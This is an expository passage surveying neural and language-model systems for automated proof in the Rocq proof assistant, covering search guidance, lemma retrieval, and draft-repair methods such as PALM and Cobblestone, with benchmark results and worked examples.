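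QEDCartographer keeps Proverbot9001's tactic predictor and adds a second model that estimates how many more steps a proof state needs. The system always continues from the partial proof with the smallest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. This is A* search, a standard method for finding short paths. The estimates for n + 0 = n are as follows.

| Tactics so far | Estimated total length |
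|---|---|
| `intros` | 4.0 |
| `induction n` | 6.0 |
| `intros`, `symmetry` | 6.1 |
| `intros`, `unfold +` | 7.2 |
| `intros`, `destruct n` | 7.6 |
| `induction n`, `reflexivity` | 5.0 |
| `induction n`, `reflexivity`, `simpl` | 5.9 |

The search begins with `intros`, but every continuation scores worse than 6.0, so it switches to `induction n`. Three more tactics, ending with `congruence`, complete the proof.

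The estimates come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for success. In theorem proving, the obvious reward comes only when a proof is finished, and random attempts rarely get that far. Rewards for intermediate progress tend to encourage tactics that don't help finish the proof. If simpler goals earn a reward, the model may learn to use `exfalso`, which replaces any goal with `False`, which is very simple but usually unprovable. If errors incur a penalty, it may learn to repeat `simpl`, which never fails.

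Sanchez-Stern and colleagues avoid both problems by assigning a value to each goal separately. A goal that needs m more steps should have the value γ^m, where γ is a number slightly below 1. If tactic a turns goal s into the set of goals f(s, a), the rule for updating the value is

V(s) = max over a of γ · ∏ V(s′), for all s′ in f(s, a).

Suppose that after `induction n` the zero case needs one step and the successor case five. With γ = 0.9, their values are 0.9 and 0.59, and the product is 0.53, or γ^6, the correct value for six remaining steps. A tactic that closes its goal leaves no subgoals, so the product is empty and equals 1, and the goal gets the value γ without an explicit reward. Training can therefore treat every subgoal in a human proof as a small theorem. The researchers kept the 15,005 subgoals whose human proofs had three to five steps and used only tactics that the predictor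 would suggest.

QEDCartographer proved 21.4% of CoqGym's test theorems, Proverbot9001 19.8%, and ASTactic 10.9%. ASTactic's rate is lower here than in its original evaluation because Sanchez-Stern and colleagues count as failures 1,379 theorems that its software could not read. With the same budget of 512 search steps, QEDCartographer and Proverbot9001 both proved 2,174 theorems, QEDCartographer alone proved another 271, and Proverbot9001 alone another 87. By these counts, QEDCartographer proved about 8% more theorems than Proverbot9001, though the paper gives 9% in one place and 11% in another. On the theorems that both proved, QEDCartographer's proofs were 26% shorter (5.9 tactics against 7.9), and it needed 27% fewer search steps.

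A test on CompCert suggests why the improvement is modest. Even a perfect estimator could have guided the search to a proof of only 3,743 of the 5,858 subgoals in the test proofs. The other 36% could not be proved from the predictor's candidate tactics in any search order. On the 3,743 reachable subgoals, following the estimator's top-ranked tactic without backtracking succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the predictor's top-ranked tactic, so better estimates could add little.

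### Combining models

If one model suggests too narrow a range of candidates, other models may supply the missing ones. Small changes in training produce models that prove different theorems, so a system called Diva combined 62 such models and needed only one to find a proof that Rocq accepted. In the comparison by Sanchez-Stern and colleagues, Diva proved 19.2% of the CoqGym test set, while ASTactic and the other single models of its family proved between 9.6% and 12.5%.

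*ProofCoop* (Kaufman, First and colleagues, 2026) lets models cooperate during a search instead of just pooling their finished proofs. It describes six kinds of collaboration. Models can predict each next step jointly. They can decide whose suggestion takes precedence by voting, bidding or stacking, which in machine learning usually means training another model to combine the others' outputs. They can also share lemmas proved during the search and complete each other's partial proofs. Partial proofs are easy to exchange because Rocq has checked every step, so one model can continue from a state that another has reached.

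In Kan and colleagues' comparison of systems, ProofCoop proved 33.0% of about 11,900 CoqGym theorems without a hammer. Its gain over QEDCartographer, which proved 21.4%, is much larger than QEDCartographer's gain over Proverbot9001, although a combination of models also benefits from any improvement in those models. With CoqHammer, ProofCoop's rate rose only to 36.0%, whereas adding the theorems that CoqHammer proves had raised QEDCartographer's rate by ten percentage points, to 31.8%. The combined models apparently already prove many of the theorems that earlier systems needed CoqHammer to prove.

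### COPRA and general language models

COPRA, the 2023 system by Thakur and colleagues, replaced the specially trained predictor with a general language model, GPT-4. GPT-4 proposes a tactic, Rocq runs it, and COPRA adds the result to the next prompt along with selected parts of the search history, including failed tactics. If a sequence of tactics makes no progress, COPRA backtracks as the older systems do.

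The model's suggestions depend on the history of failures. Proverbot9001, by contrast, ranks its candidate tactics for a proof state once, and when one fails, the search moves to the next on the list. GPT-4 can use an error message about a nonexistent name or a missing lemma argument to correct the tactic.

Kan and colleagues call COPRA the strongest language-model agent among earlier systems for Rocq because it proved 57 of 118 CompCert theorems (48.3%). That rate does not support the ranking, because Proverbot9001 had already proved 98 of the 118 (by Thakur and colleagues' count, which is one higher than the original paper's). COPRA therefore failed on at least 41 theorems that Proverbot9001 had proved. However, COPRA was limited to 60 queries per theorem and had not been trained specifically on CompCert's proofs. A general model's ability to prove dozens of CompCert theorems under these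 conditions was more significant than the success rate itself.

### Wasted attempts and the missing plan

Zhang and colleagues recorded every tactic the search tried in four of the tools they studied. The tools needed the most attempts in the first few steps of a proof. On theorems they failed to prove, the tools made many more attempts throughout, mainly because the models gave high probabilities to tactics that caused errors or led back to known states.

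Most of these models judge each step largely in isolation. To account for tactic order, Zhang and colleagues searched 57,719 human proofs for pairs of tactics that often occur in succession, and moved candidates that continue such a pair to the front of the list. This increased the number of proved theorems by 8% on average. ASTactic proved 240 new theorems, but its total rose by only 90, from 1,595 to 1,685. It must therefore have lost 150 theorems that it proved before, because under a fixed budget any reordering that makes some proofs reachable puts others out of reach.

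Pairs of tactics are still far from a plan for a whole proof. *PRoofster* (Agrawal, First and colleagues), which presents a web interface to Proverbot9001, describes a lemma about `list_forall2`, a relation that holds between two lists if a given property holds for each pair of corresponding elements. The lemma is that if the relation holds between a1 and b1, and between a2 and b2, then it holds between a1 joined to a2 and b1 joined to b2. Proverbot9001 tried several inductions on the lists and failed. In the example, a developer looks at the search tree and suggests `induction 1`, which does induction on the assumption that a1 and b1 are related and gives a more useful induction hypothesis. With that single hint, Proverbot9001 completes the proof.

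The value of an induction becomes clear only several steps later, but the step-by-step systems have no place to record a plan such as "prove this by induction on the relation", and they cannot state a helpful lemma first. Kan and colleagues see the fixed search procedure as the obstacle because it limits even a capable model to predicting the next tactic.

Another response is to make the steps larger. In *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models*, Fang, Yao and Xiong (2026) used a language model to turn strategies from the proofs of 11,725 theorems in Rocq's standard library into new tactics. One of these performs an induction, simplifies, and tries to close the resulting equations in a single step. When CoqHammer fails on a goal, the search applies such a tactic and calls CoqHammer again on whatever remains. The search takes little compute because it doesn't run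 a language model. On 6,199 theorems from CompCert and three other projects, CoqHammer proved 24% more theorems with the new tactics than without them. When Fang and colleagues gave the improved hammer to the coding agent Claude Code, the agent proved about 10% more theorems and used about 10% fewer tokens, so this kind of search was still useful in 2026 as a tool for an agent.

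## Retrieving lemmas and similar proofs from the project

A model that was not trained on CompCert can write `apply load_store_similar_2` only if its input shows that this lemma exists. Retrieval is the choice of which premises and earlier proofs to put in the input, which is far too small to hold the whole project. An average CompCert theorem has over 13,000 premises in scope. Rango, the system of Thompson and colleagues, gives its language model 512 tokens of lemma statements (a token is a word or part of a word), enough for perhaps ten lemmas.

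This choice is hard because the lemma a proof needs may look quite unlike the goal. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving*, give an example from the proof of the four-colour theorem, where `exp2R s` stands for 2^s. The main step in one of its lemmas is to show that dividing m by 2^s and then multiplying by 2^s gives m again:

```
exp2R s * (m / exp2R s) == m
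```

The proof brings the two powers of 2 together with the lemma `mulRCA`, which states that `x * (y * z) == y * (x * z)`. This lemma is about multiplication in general, and its statement doesn't mention `exp2R`.

### Ranking lemmas by shared words

Many retrievers for Rocq score a lemma by the words it shares with the goal, using TF-IDF or BM25, two standard methods from text search. Both ignore word order, and both give more weight to a shared word if few lemmas contain it. If n of the N available lemmas contain the word w, its weight is

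idf(w) = ln(N / n).

In its simplest form, TF-IDF multiplies this weight by f(w, L), the number of times w occurs in lemma L, and adds up the results for all words w in the goal:

TF-IDF(L) = Σ f(w, L) · idf(w).

BM25 reduces the effect of repeated words and corrects for the length of the lemma:

BM25(L) = Σ idf(w) · f(w, L) · (k + 1) / (f(w, L) + k · (1 − b + b · |L| / avg)).

|L| is the length of the lemma, avg is the average length, and k and b are constants, often 1.2 and 0.75. (BM25 usually computes idf slightly differently, which makes almost no difference here.) With these values, in a lemma of average length, a word that occurs once contributes its weight, a word that occurs twice contributes 1.38 times its weight, and a word that occurs four times contributes 1.69 times its weight.

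This example compares `mulRCA` with an invented lemma about powers of 2, `exp2R (s + 1) == 2 * exp2R s`, assuming 1,000 lemmas are available. For simplicity, the calculation ignores variables and treats both lemmas as average in length.

| Word in the goal | Lemmas containing it | Weight | Occurrences in the `exp2R` lemma | Occurrences in `mulRCA` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `exp2R` | 10 | 4.61 | 2 | 0 |
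| `*` | 200 | 1.61 | 1 | 4 |
| `==` | 500 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| TF-IDF score | | | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| BM25 score | | | 8.6 | 3.4 |

Both methods rank the unhelpful lemma higher. Under BM25, a single occurrence of `exp2R` adds more to a lemma's score than everything `mulRCA` has in common with the goal, so all ten lemmas about `exp2R` would rank above `mulRCA` unless they were unusually long. A retriever that returns only the top eight lemmas would leave `mulRCA` out.

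### Retrieval before every tactic

Rango retrieves both lemma statements and complete earlier proofs, and it does so again before each tactic:

1. It looks for similar proofs earlier in the same file and in the project files on which that file depends. It uses BM25, with identifiers as the words, to compare the current proof state with every state that occurs in those proofs. A proof's score is the score of its best-matching state.
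2. It ranks the statements of lemmas from the same files with TF-IDF.
3. The language model reads the best proofs (up to 1,024 tokens), the best lemma statements (512), the theorem and the script so far (512), and the proof state (1,024). It then generates one tactic.
4. Rocq runs the tactic. If the tactic fails, Rango discards the attempt and starts the proof again from the beginning. If goals remain open, it returns to step 1.

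Rango compares intermediate proof states, so it can find a useful proof even when that proof's theorem looks different from the current one. When an attempt fails, Rango restarts without keeping a record of it and relies on the model's randomness to produce a different attempt. Thompson and colleagues compared this method with two versions of best-first search, which always extends the partial proof that the model rates highest. On 500 theorems, Rango proved 150 with restarts, and 142 and 125 with the two versions of best-first search.

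The language model is DeepSeek-Coder, a fairly small model with 1.3 billion parameters. Thompson and colleagues trained it further on CoqStoq's training projects, running retrieval for every training example the same way as in testing. This let the model learn to use text retrieved from a project as well as to write tactics.

A lemma from CompCert shows how the parts work together. In the proof that compilation preserves behaviour, a memory injection maps memory blocks of one program to those of another. The lemma `memval_inject_compose` states that if cell content v1 corresponds to v2 under one such map, and v2 to v3 under another, then v1 corresponds to v3 under the composed map. Rango retrieves the proof of `val_inject_compose`, which makes the same claim about values and comes from another file. That proof would fail here as a whole, but its beginning is useful, and Rango writes:

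```
intros. inv H; inv H0; econstructor.
```

`inv` is a CompCert tactic for case analysis on a hypothesis. The proof state has now changed, and Rango retrieves a different proof, which ends with `eapply val_inject_incr; eauto`, along with the statement of `val_inject_compose`. It combines the two to close the last goal with `eapply val_inject_compose; eauto`. Neither Tactician nor Proverbot9001 proved this lemma.

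On the whole CoqStoq test set, Rango proved 3,325 of 10,396 theorems (32.0%), 29% more than Tactician and 66% more than Proverbot9001.

| Project | Theorems | Rango | Tactician | Proverbot9001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 6,091 | 32.5% | 23.4% | 21.5% |
| Four-colour theorem | 1,341 | 15.8% | 11.6% | 9.9% |
| MathClasses | 763 | 39.7% | 31.7% | 12.8% |
| Buchberger | 658 | 27.4% | 22.8% | 15.7% |
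| RegLang | 318 | 13.2% | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| PolTac | 259 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 54.1% |
| Huffman | 256 | 32.0% | 22.3% | 18.4% |
| Zfc | 207 | 36.2% | 37.7% | 17.9% |
| ZornsLemma | 175 | 29.1% | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| ExtLib | 165 | 63.6% | 61.8% | 19.4% |
| DBLib | 138 | 53.6% | 48.6% | 37.0% |
| HoareTut | 25 | 32.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| All | 10,396 | 32.0% | 24.8% | 19.3% |

Rango proved 750 more theorems than Tactician, and CompCert accounts for 550 of that difference. The lead is much smaller on PnVRocqLib and Coq-BB5, the two projects newer than Rango's language model, where Rango proved 352 of 1,171 theorems and Tactician proved 331. CompCert may have been in the model's original training data, or the two newer projects may suit Tactician better. Rango also ran on a graphics card, which Tactician isn't built to use. The two systems prove rather different theorems, and together they proved 37.2%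 of the test set.

### What the retrieved text contributes

To find out which parts of the retrieved text matter, Thompson and colleagues trained versions of Rango without some of those parts and tested them on the same 500 theorems.

| Retrieved text | Theorems proved (of 500) |
|---|---|
| Proofs and lemma statements | 150 |
| Proofs only | 145 |
| Lemma statements only | 102 |
| Neither | 93 |
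| Both, with proofs chosen only once, at the start | 111 |

Retrieving similar proofs raised the number of theorems Rango proved from 102 to 150, an increase of 47%. Adding lemma statements to the proofs brought only five more theorems, which could be due to chance. The lemma statements probably added little because the retrieved proofs already name many of the useful lemmas and show how to apply them. Repeating the retrieval, as Rango does, also matters, since proofs chosen from the theorem statement alone helped much less.

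Retrieval can partly replace training on the project. In the comparison of splits described earlier, Rango proved 160 theorems without training on the test projects, while the version without retrieval proved 127 after training on other files from those projects.

A much simpler method does almost as well. Thompson and colleagues trained a version of Rango that skips ranking and uses only the lines directly before the theorem. It proved 31.3% of the CoqStoq test set, compared with 32.0% for the original. Most of the gain seems to come from showing the model some nearby proofs, and careful ranking adds little on average. Ranking helps when the needed lemma is far away. For example, Rango proved CompCert's `swap_cmpu_bool` with the lemma `Int.swap_cmpu`, which comes from a different file and isn't used in any earlier proof in the current file. A hybrid that alternates between the two versions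 proved 33.5%.

### Reusing tactics from nearby proofs

Tactician depends even more on nearby proofs, and it needs neither a language model nor advance training. *The Tactician (extended version)* (Blaauwbroek, Urban and Geuvers, 2020) describes a tool that learns from the scripts users write and either suggests the next tactic or searches for a whole proof. *Tactic Learning and Proving for the Coq Proof Assistant* (2020), by the same researchers, also presents the method. Tactician records each tactic with the proof state in which the user ran it. In a new state, it uses a k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) method to find the most similar recorded states, then tries the tactics used there.

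Tactician describes a proof state by its identifiers and by pairs of identifiers that are adjacent in the syntax tree. For the equation (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), these features include `plus`, `eq` and the pair `eq_plus`. The similarity of two states is the total idf weight of the features they share, divided by the total idf weight of the features that occur in either.

Tactician records whole tactics in a database, so it can use a project's own tactics as soon as someone has used them in a proof. But it can only repeat a tactic exactly as recorded, including the names of lemmas. In a test on Rocq's standard library, the database lacked the tactic from the human proof in about 23% of cases.

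Tactician proves more lemmas with a fast, approximate lookup than with an exact one, even though the approximate lookup occasionally misses a good match. The approximate lookup makes about a thousand predictions per second. In 40 seconds per lemma, it proved 34.0% of the standard library's 10,416 lemmas, compared with 29.9% for an exact lookup in the same database. A later version also used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. According to *Online Machine Learning Techniques for Coq* (2021), running both methods in parallel raised the success rate from the older k-NN's 33.7% to 40.4%, again in 40 seconds.

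*Graph2Tac* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the project's own proofs contribute. The test used 2,000 theorems from packages that the systems had not trained on, and the reported success rates exclude two packages that would have distorted the comparison. With access to proofs up to the current point, k-NN proved 25.8% of the theorems. With access only to proofs from the training packages, it proved 15.0%. Most of the difference came from proofs in the same file, which is consistent with the good result of Rango's simple version.

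### Computing the meaning of a new definition

Graph2Tac, the neural network that Blaauwbroek and colleagues tested alongside Tactician, can apply a lemma that no recorded proof has used, which Tactician can't do. It represents each definition and lemma statement by an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that are adjusted during training to help predict tactics. A project that is new to the network has no such embeddings.

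Blaauwbroek and colleagues therefore trained a second part of the network to compute an embedding from the content of a definition, using the embeddings of known definitions as targets. For a new function such as `f x := x + x`, it combines the embeddings of addition and of the natural numbers. If a later definition uses `f`, the network uses the embedding of `f` to compute the embedding of that definition. When Graph2Tac needs an argument for a tactic such as `apply`, it compares the embeddings of everything in scope and can choose a lemma that did not appear in any of its training proofs.

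With computed embeddings, Graph2Tac proved 26.1% of the sampled theorems. A version that was not trained to compute them, and gave new definitions random embeddings instead, proved 17.4%, the same as CoqHammer. The network's input includes only the structure of a definition. If it had to compute embeddings for the truth values `true` and `false` from scratch, the two would be identical, because these definitions differ only in name. Surprisingly, adding names lowered the success rate to 24.1%. Blaauwbroek and colleagues suspect that the names made the training task too easy.

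Graph2Tac has a fixed set of tactics and doesn't learn from new proof scripts, so it can't use a new project's custom tactics. Its strengths and weaknesses are nearly the opposite of Tactician's, and when the two shared the time limit, they proved 33.2% of the theorems, far more than either did alone. Rango combines some advantages of both, since its language model can copy a custom tactic from a retrieved proof and insert a lemma from a retrieved statement. Even so, Rango and Graph2Tac each proved theorems that the other missed. On the 496 theorems that allowed a fair comparison, Rango proved 276 and Graph2Tac 265, for a total of 319 distinct theorems.

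### Matching proofs and plans instead of words

Rango and Tactician both rely on similar goals having similar proofs. *RocqStar* (Kozyrev, Khramov and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,927 theorems from IMM, a project about memory in concurrent programs. For each of the 1.86 million pairs of theorems, it measured the BM25 similarity of the two statements and the edit distance between the two proofs, i.e. how many tactics must be inserted, deleted or changed to turn one proof into the other. The correlation between the two measures was −0.15, whereas it would be close to −1 if similar statements always had similar proofs.

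They then trained a model to predict from two statements how similar their proofs would be. Complete theorems alone would have given too little training data, so they also used the intermediate goals of each proof, pairing each goal with the rest of the proof. This gave them 76,524 examples from CompCert, IMM and two related projects. An embedding model without this training did no better than counting shared words, and when Thompson and colleagues put such a model into Rango, the success rate fell from 32.0% to 22.0%.

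In the test, a language model had 12 attempts at each of 300 IMM theorems and was given the seven highest-ranked theorems from the same file, with their proofs. For theorems whose human proofs have five to eight tactics, the learned ranking raised the success rate from 18% to 25% with GPT-4o and from 28% to 36% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For shorter and longer proofs, the gains were only three to five percentage points, about as large as the variation between runs. Kozyrev and colleagues think similar statements usually have similar proofs when the proofs are short, and that long proofs rarely resemble any other. The training data included intermediate goals from IMM itself, though none from the test theorems, so the result is weak evidence of how the ranking would perform on a completely new project.

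Sun and colleagues' ReCent-Prover retrieves lemmas and earlier proofs based on the strategy that a proof is likely to follow. Before the tests, a language model writes a short description of every lemma in plain English. It describes `mulRCA` as changing the order of multiplication and helping to rewrite nested products. When CoqHammer fails on a goal, the model writes a plan for the proof, and the system looks for lemmas whose descriptions are close in meaning to a step of the plan. In the `exp2R` example, one step is to rearrange the multiplication, so the system retrieves `mulRCA`. It finds earlier proofs in the same way, by comparing plans, and passes on eight lemmas and eight proofs.

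Using OpenAI's o4-mini, ReCent-Prover proved 138 of 200 theorems drawn at random from CoqStoq (69%). This is more than double Rango's rate on the full test set, but results from four versions on the same 200 theorems show that better retrieval explains only a small part of the difference.

| Retrieval | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 118 | 130 |
| Plans and descriptions | 128 | 138 |

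With plain BM25 retrieval and no other additions, o4-mini and CoqHammer together proved 59% of the theorems. Retrieval from plans added ten theorems without reflection, using 95% more tokens, and eight with reflection, using 47% more.

The other addition is reflection, in which the model criticises tactics that Rocq has accepted. In one example, the goal is to show that a joined list of data items is correctly aligned in memory from position `pos` exactly when both parts are. The model began with `intros l1 l2 pos. induction l1`. This fixed the starting position before the induction, so the induction hypothesis did not cover the rest of the list, which starts further along. Rocq accepted these tactics, but the reflection step identified the hypothesis as too weak, and the model completed the proof on the next attempt.

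### Lemmas that the ranking leaves out

Better ranking makes the decisive lemma more likely to reach the model, but there is always a cutoff. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the lemma falls below it, the model must find a much harder proof or reprove what the library already contains. The proof may still use the omitted lemma if the model guesses its name from the project's naming pattern or, in ReCent-Prover, if CoqHammer selects it independently, but neither is reliable.

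Passing on more lemmas would help only up to a point, since irrelevant text in the input can make a language model perform worse. A fixed retriever also doesn't let the model request more lemmas. A failed attempt may show that the proof needs a fact about, say, pointer alignment, but the retriever will still rank lemmas by the same formula.

Coding agents avoid this restriction because they can search the project themselves. Kozyrev and colleagues built an agent that can query Rocq for lemmas. When they replaced its learned ranking with word overlap, its success rate on 50 theorems fell from 66% to 62%, a difference of only two theorems.

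## Drafting a whole proof, then repairing or dividing it

A language model can also write the complete proof script before Rocq checks any of it. Whole-proof generation lets the model follow a plan, such as an induction with a particular lemma for each case. But the model writes without access to the proof states its tactics produce, and a single wrong name makes Rocq reject the script. Since 2024, researchers have therefore built systems that repair a rejected draft or divide the theorem into parts a hammer can prove.

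### What a single draft achieves

In the pilot study *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?*, Ryan, Erfan and colleagues (August 2026) measured how often a single draft succeeds without retrieval, search or repair. They gave six models with downloadable weights one attempt at each of 100 CoqStoq theorems. The input was the theorem's source file up to the theorem itself, so the models saw earlier definitions and proofs from that file but nothing from other files.

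| Model | Parameters | Proved (of 100) | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 12 | Scripts that don't fit the project's libraries or notation |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 8 | The same |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite | 16 billion | 1 | 93 syntax errors |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35 billion | 0 | 98 answers cut off |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 billion | 0 | 60 syntax errors, 28 answers cut off, 9 empty |
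| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 0 | 59 answers cut off, 41 syntax errors |

Qwen's and GPT-OSS's scores of zero are weak evidence about whether they can reason about Rocq. The study capped each answer at 4,096 tokens, and Qwen's answers averaged 4,070, so nearly all of them hit the cap. GPT-OSS never produced a complete script that Rocq could parse. Gemma's results are more informative. It proved 8 of the 34 theorems whose human proof has at most three lines, 4 of the 43 with four to ten lines, and none of the 23 with longer proofs. Three of Rocq's standard automatic tactics, tried one after another, proved seven theorems, including three that no model proved.

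### Repairing a draft with rules and a hammer

In *Proof Automation with Large Language Models*, Lu, Delaware and Zhang (2024) examined the errors in such drafts more closely. They had GPT-3.5 write one script for each of 579 theorems from Verdi, a project that verifies distributed systems, and classified the first error in each failed script by hand. They then built PALM, a system with a repair rule for most of the common errors.

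| First error in the script | Share of 520 errors | PALM's response |
|---|---|---|
| Applies a lemma or hypothesis that doesn't match the goal | 49.6% | Passes the lemma to `qsimpl`, a CoqHammer tactic that looks for another way to use it |
| Uses a name that doesn't exist | 15.2% | Tries existing names, the most similar first, until Rocq accepts one |
| Rewrites with an equation whose left side isn't in the goal | 11.7% | Passes the equation to `qsimpl` |
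| Introduces a name already in use, or has nothing to introduce | 10.8% | Adds an apostrophe to the name, or deletes the `intros` |
| Uses a tactic on the wrong kind of goal or argument | 8.5% | Passes any lemma involved to `qsimpl` |
| Uses the wrong bullet, or starts a new case too early | 3.7% | Corrects the bullet, or backtracks if the old case is still open |
| Other | 0.6% | Backtracks |

For example, GPT-3.5 wrote `apply in_remove_all`, but the project has no such lemma. PALM tried similar names and found that `in_remove_all_preserve` closes the goal.

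Lu and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 often gets the structure of a proof right but the details wrong. For instance, it often uses induction where a theorem needs it but fails to finish the individual cases. They based this conclusion on reading the scripts. Error counts alone couldn't establish it, because a badly planned proof also fails with some local error, and the first error hides any later ones.

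When no rule helps, PALM backtracks. It calls CoqHammer on the current goal, and if that fails, it undoes the last tactic and calls CoqHammer again. If it reaches the start of a case without success, it deletes the tactic that split the goal, along with all the resulting cases, and continues from there.

GPT-3.5 wrote the following draft for a lemma stating that a ≤ a · a for every integer a. Rocq defines an integer as zero, a positive number or a negative number, so `destruct a` produces three cases.

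| Line of the draft | What happens |
|---|---|
| `intros. destruct a.` | Rocq accepts it and opens the three cases. |
| `- reflexivity.` | This proves the case of zero. |
| `- induction p.` | Rocq accepts the induction on the positive number p. Positive numbers are in binary form, so it opens three further cases: odd, even and one. |
| `+ simpl. ring.` | `simpl` works, but `ring` proves only equations and fails. CoqHammer fails too, both after `simpl` and without it. PALM deletes the whole induction, and CoqHammer then proves the positive case directly. |
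| `+ apply Z_le_dec.` | PALM has deleted this line with the induction. |
| `+ apply Z.le_refl.` | The same. |
| `- apply Z.eq_le_incl.` | Rocq accepts it, but the new goal is a = a · a, which is false for negative a. CoqHammer fails, PALM undoes the line, and CoqHammer proves the original inequality. |

The repaired proof is shorter than the draft:

```
intros. destruct a.
- reflexivity.
- hfcrush use: Zlt_le_succ, Pos2Z.is_pos, Z.le_mul_diag_r.
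- hfcrush.
```

`hfcrush` is another CoqHammer tactic. Only the division into three cases and the proof of the easiest one remain from the model's work.

With GPT-3.5, PALM proved 4,377 of 10,842 CoqGym theorems (40.4%), while GPT-3.5's unrepaired drafts proved 402 (3.7%). Most of the gain comes from backtracking, since PALM proved only 6.5% without it. Switching off any single repair rule lowered the full system's rate only to between 37.8% and 39.2%. An earlier method, Draft, Sketch, and Prove, proved 22.9%. It uses a hammer to fill gaps in a model's proof sketch but doesn't repair the sketch.

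The quality of the draft matters surprisingly little. Llama-3-8B proved only seven theorems with its own drafts, but PALM proved 31.7% of the theorems using the same model. Backtracking can remove nearly all of a draft, leaving CoqHammer to prove almost the original theorem. Lu and colleagues did not run CoqHammer alone, but it proved 25% of CoqGym's test set in Yang and Deng's earlier study. The model therefore probably contributed nothing to many of PALM's proofs.

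### Filling holes in the editor

Someone who writes a proof by hand may already have the structure and want help with only a few goals. Kozyrev, Solovev and colleagues (2024), in *CoqPilot, a plugin for LLM-based generation of proofs*, describe an extension to the editor VS Code for this situation. The user writes the tactic `admit` wherever a part is missing. This sets the goal aside so that work on the rest can continue, but Rocq doesn't count the proof as complete. CoqPilot then works through the file:

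1. It finds each `admit` and reads the goal and hypotheses at that point from Rocq.
2. It asks several language models for a proof, and includes theorems from the same file with their proofs as examples. Tools that don't use a language model, such as CoqHammer and Tactician, can supply further candidates.
3. It has Rocq check each candidate.
4. It replaces the `admit` with a candidate that works.

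Kozyrev and colleagues tested the approach on 300 theorems from IMM, the project about memory in concurrent programs, and treated each entire proof as one hole. They used only theorems whose human proofs have at most 20 tactics, which make up 83% of the project. GPT-4o had 12 attempts per theorem, GPT-3.5 had 20 and Claude had 7. Solovev, Khramov and colleagues later ran newer models on the same theorems (*CoqPilot benchmarking framework*).

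| Method | Human proof up to 4 tactics (131 theorems) | 5 to 8 tactics (98) | 9 to 20 tactics (71) | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoqHammer | 23% | 4% | 0% | 11% |
| Tactician | 45% | 23% | 10% | 29% |
| Claude (2024 test) | 21% | 7% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 17% | 6% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 26% | 15% | 34% |
| All methods of the 2024 test together | 71% | 45% | 23% | 51% |
| o1 (later test) | 66% | 31% | 8% | 41% |
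| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (later test) | 73% | 41% | 27% | 51% |

In 2024, Tactician, CoqHammer and the language models proved more theorems together than any of them did alone, because the sets of theorems they proved only partly overlapped. Soon afterwards, Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone proved as many as the combination had.

GPT-4o needed the examples from the file. On a sample of 50 theorems, it proved none without examples, 8% with one, and 32% with as many as would fit. In a similar test by Solovev and colleagues, it proved 40% with 42 examples on average and 28% with only the seven nearest theorems. With the seven most similar theorems by TF-IDF, it proved 38%, one theorem fewer than with the full set.

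If every candidate fails, CoqPilot can send Rocq's error message back to the model and ask for a correction. This uses many tokens, so it was off in the main test. In a separate trial with 50 theorems, two rounds of correction produced only two more proofs. In *Baldur*, Rabe and colleagues (2023) had earlier trained a model specifically for such corrections in Isabelle, another proof assistant. One correction per failed proof added 266 proofs (4.2%), and correcting drafts worked better than spending the same number of attempts on fresh ones.

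### Keeping the sound parts of a failed proof

Rocq normally stops at the first error in a script, so one bad line can hide several correct cases further down. Cobblestone, the system by Kasibatla and colleagues, finds and keeps those cases. It first calls CoqHammer on the goal. If that fails, it asks the language model for four complete proofs and runs each in what Kasibatla and colleagues call fail-safe mode:

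- When a tactic fails, fail-safe mode replaces it and the rest of that case with `admit`, and moves on to the next case.
- If the failure comes after a tactic that has already split the goal, but before the first bullet, fail-safe mode goes back to the split and puts an `admit` in each resulting case.
- If the draft has too many or too few cases, fail-safe mode removes the surplus bullets or adds the missing ones.

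The resulting script runs to the end and has holes only where something failed. Cobblestone then applies the same procedure to each hole, starting with CoqHammer.

Kasibatla and colleagues illustrate this with the lemma `in_adj_exists` from coq-wigderson, a verified graph-colouring project. The project stores a graph `g` as a map from each node to the set of its neighbours. `M.find j g` looks up node `j` in that map, and `adj g j` returns its neighbours, or the empty set if the graph has no such node. According to the lemma, if `i` is in `adj g j`, then the map has an entry for `j`, and that entry contains `i`. GPT-4's draft correctly proposes `adj g j` as the entry and splits the goal in two, but its proofs of both halves fail:

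```
intros g i j H. exists (adj g j). split.
- reflexivity.
- contradiction.
```

Cobblestone keeps the first line. CoqHammer immediately proves the second half, that `i` is in `adj g j`, since this is the lemma's assumption. It can't prove the first half, `M.find j g = Some (adj g j)`, so Cobblestone asks GPT-4 for new drafts of that goal alone. One of them begins by unfolding the definitions and then fails at a rewrite. Cobblestone keeps the unfolding, and CoqHammer does the rest:

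```
intros g i j H. exists (adj g j). split.
- unfold adj, M.find in *. hammer.
- hammer.
```

The evaluation used four sets of 100 theorems and up to 20 drafts per theorem, including drafts for subgoals. Kasibatla and colleagues ran PALM 15 times on each theorem so that on average it used about as many tokens as Cobblestone.

| Method (GPT-4 where it needs a model) | CoqGym | coq-wigderson | PnVRocqLib | Coq-BB5 |
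|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoqHammer | 30% | 27% | 23% | 27% |
| 20 drafts, no repair | 25% | 19% | 25% | 31% |
| PALM, 15 runs | 52% | 30% | 35% | 41% |
| Cobblestone | 48% | 38% | 44% | 43% |

Cobblestone did better than PALM on the three newer projects and worse on CoqGym, which GPT-4 may have seen in training. Without CoqHammer, Cobblestone proved only 25% of the CoqGym theorems and 16% of those from coq-wigderson. Asking for new drafts of the holes helped less than the design suggests. The first four drafts and CoqHammer were enough for 44 of the 48 CoqGym theorems that Cobblestone proved and 31 of the 38 from coq-wigderson.

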